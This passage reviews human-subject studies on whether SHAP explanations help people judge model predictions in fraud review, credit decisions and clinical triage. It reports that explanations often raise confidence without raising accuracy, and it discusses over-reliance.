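*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 37 people and 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, including real card payments, and the models were LightGBM and logistic regression. Reviewers saw a risk score, with or without a chart of the four largest SHAP values and short written reasons based on them. The researchers compared eight ways of filling in absent features and randomised which one each reviewer saw for each case.

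No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made reviewers more confident. The table shows odds ratios for six of the eight versions. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from showing no explanation. Clarity is compared with the average explanation instead.

| How absent features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
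| Each absent feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

The accuracy estimates are imprecise. The standard error for marginal SHAP implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 1.09, which is consistent with anything from a substantial loss of accuracy to a small gain. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier fraud experiment that included TreeSHAP and had only three professional analysts.

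The confidence results are more worrying because two of the versions that raised reviewers' confidence were also the hardest to compute accurately. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the SHAP values so that explanations would be fast enough. The feature with the longest bar matched the top feature from a slower KernelSHAP calculation only 63% of the time for conditional SHAP, and 53% of the time for the version using values that would change the prediction.

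Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. Higher confidence without higher accuracy fits that concern, but it doesn't show that SHAP made reviewers follow more wrong scores. The study also found that common technical metrics for explanations did not predict which explanations people would find clear. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence.

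### Credit and medicine

The clearest positive result comes from *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a framework for testing explanations with people. On the German credit dataset, people working alone were right 50% of the time, while people with AI assistance were right 55% to 76% of the time, depending on the condition. People who saw SHAP or Integrated Gradients explanations did better than both people working alone and the AI alone, but people who saw only the AI's predictions did not.

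The benefit did not appear on RCDV, the second dataset, where accuracy with assistance was 53% to 58% and AI generally had no significant effect. Among the tested methods, SHAP produced the least over-reliance in the German credit task but the most in the RCDV task. So a good result on one task is weak evidence that SHAP will help people recognise a model's mistakes on another.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a study in which 288 people each decided on eight loan requests. Feature-based explanations, the broad category that includes SHAP, didn't improve accuracy compared with other kinds of AI assistance. Showing people that the model's confidence was high made them rely on it more. With only eight decisions per person, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

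A thesis by Orlowska illustrates how favourable opinions of explanations can accompany poor decisions. Clinicians used predictions about whether to admit or discharge COVID-19 patients, with explanations from SHAP or a decision-tree method. They rated SHAP as easier to understand. Overall, they followed 86% of the predictions, although only 50% were correct. Even if every prediction they rejected was wrong, they still followed 72% of the wrong ones. This suggests over-reliance, but the clinicians might have followed the same predictions without an explanation.
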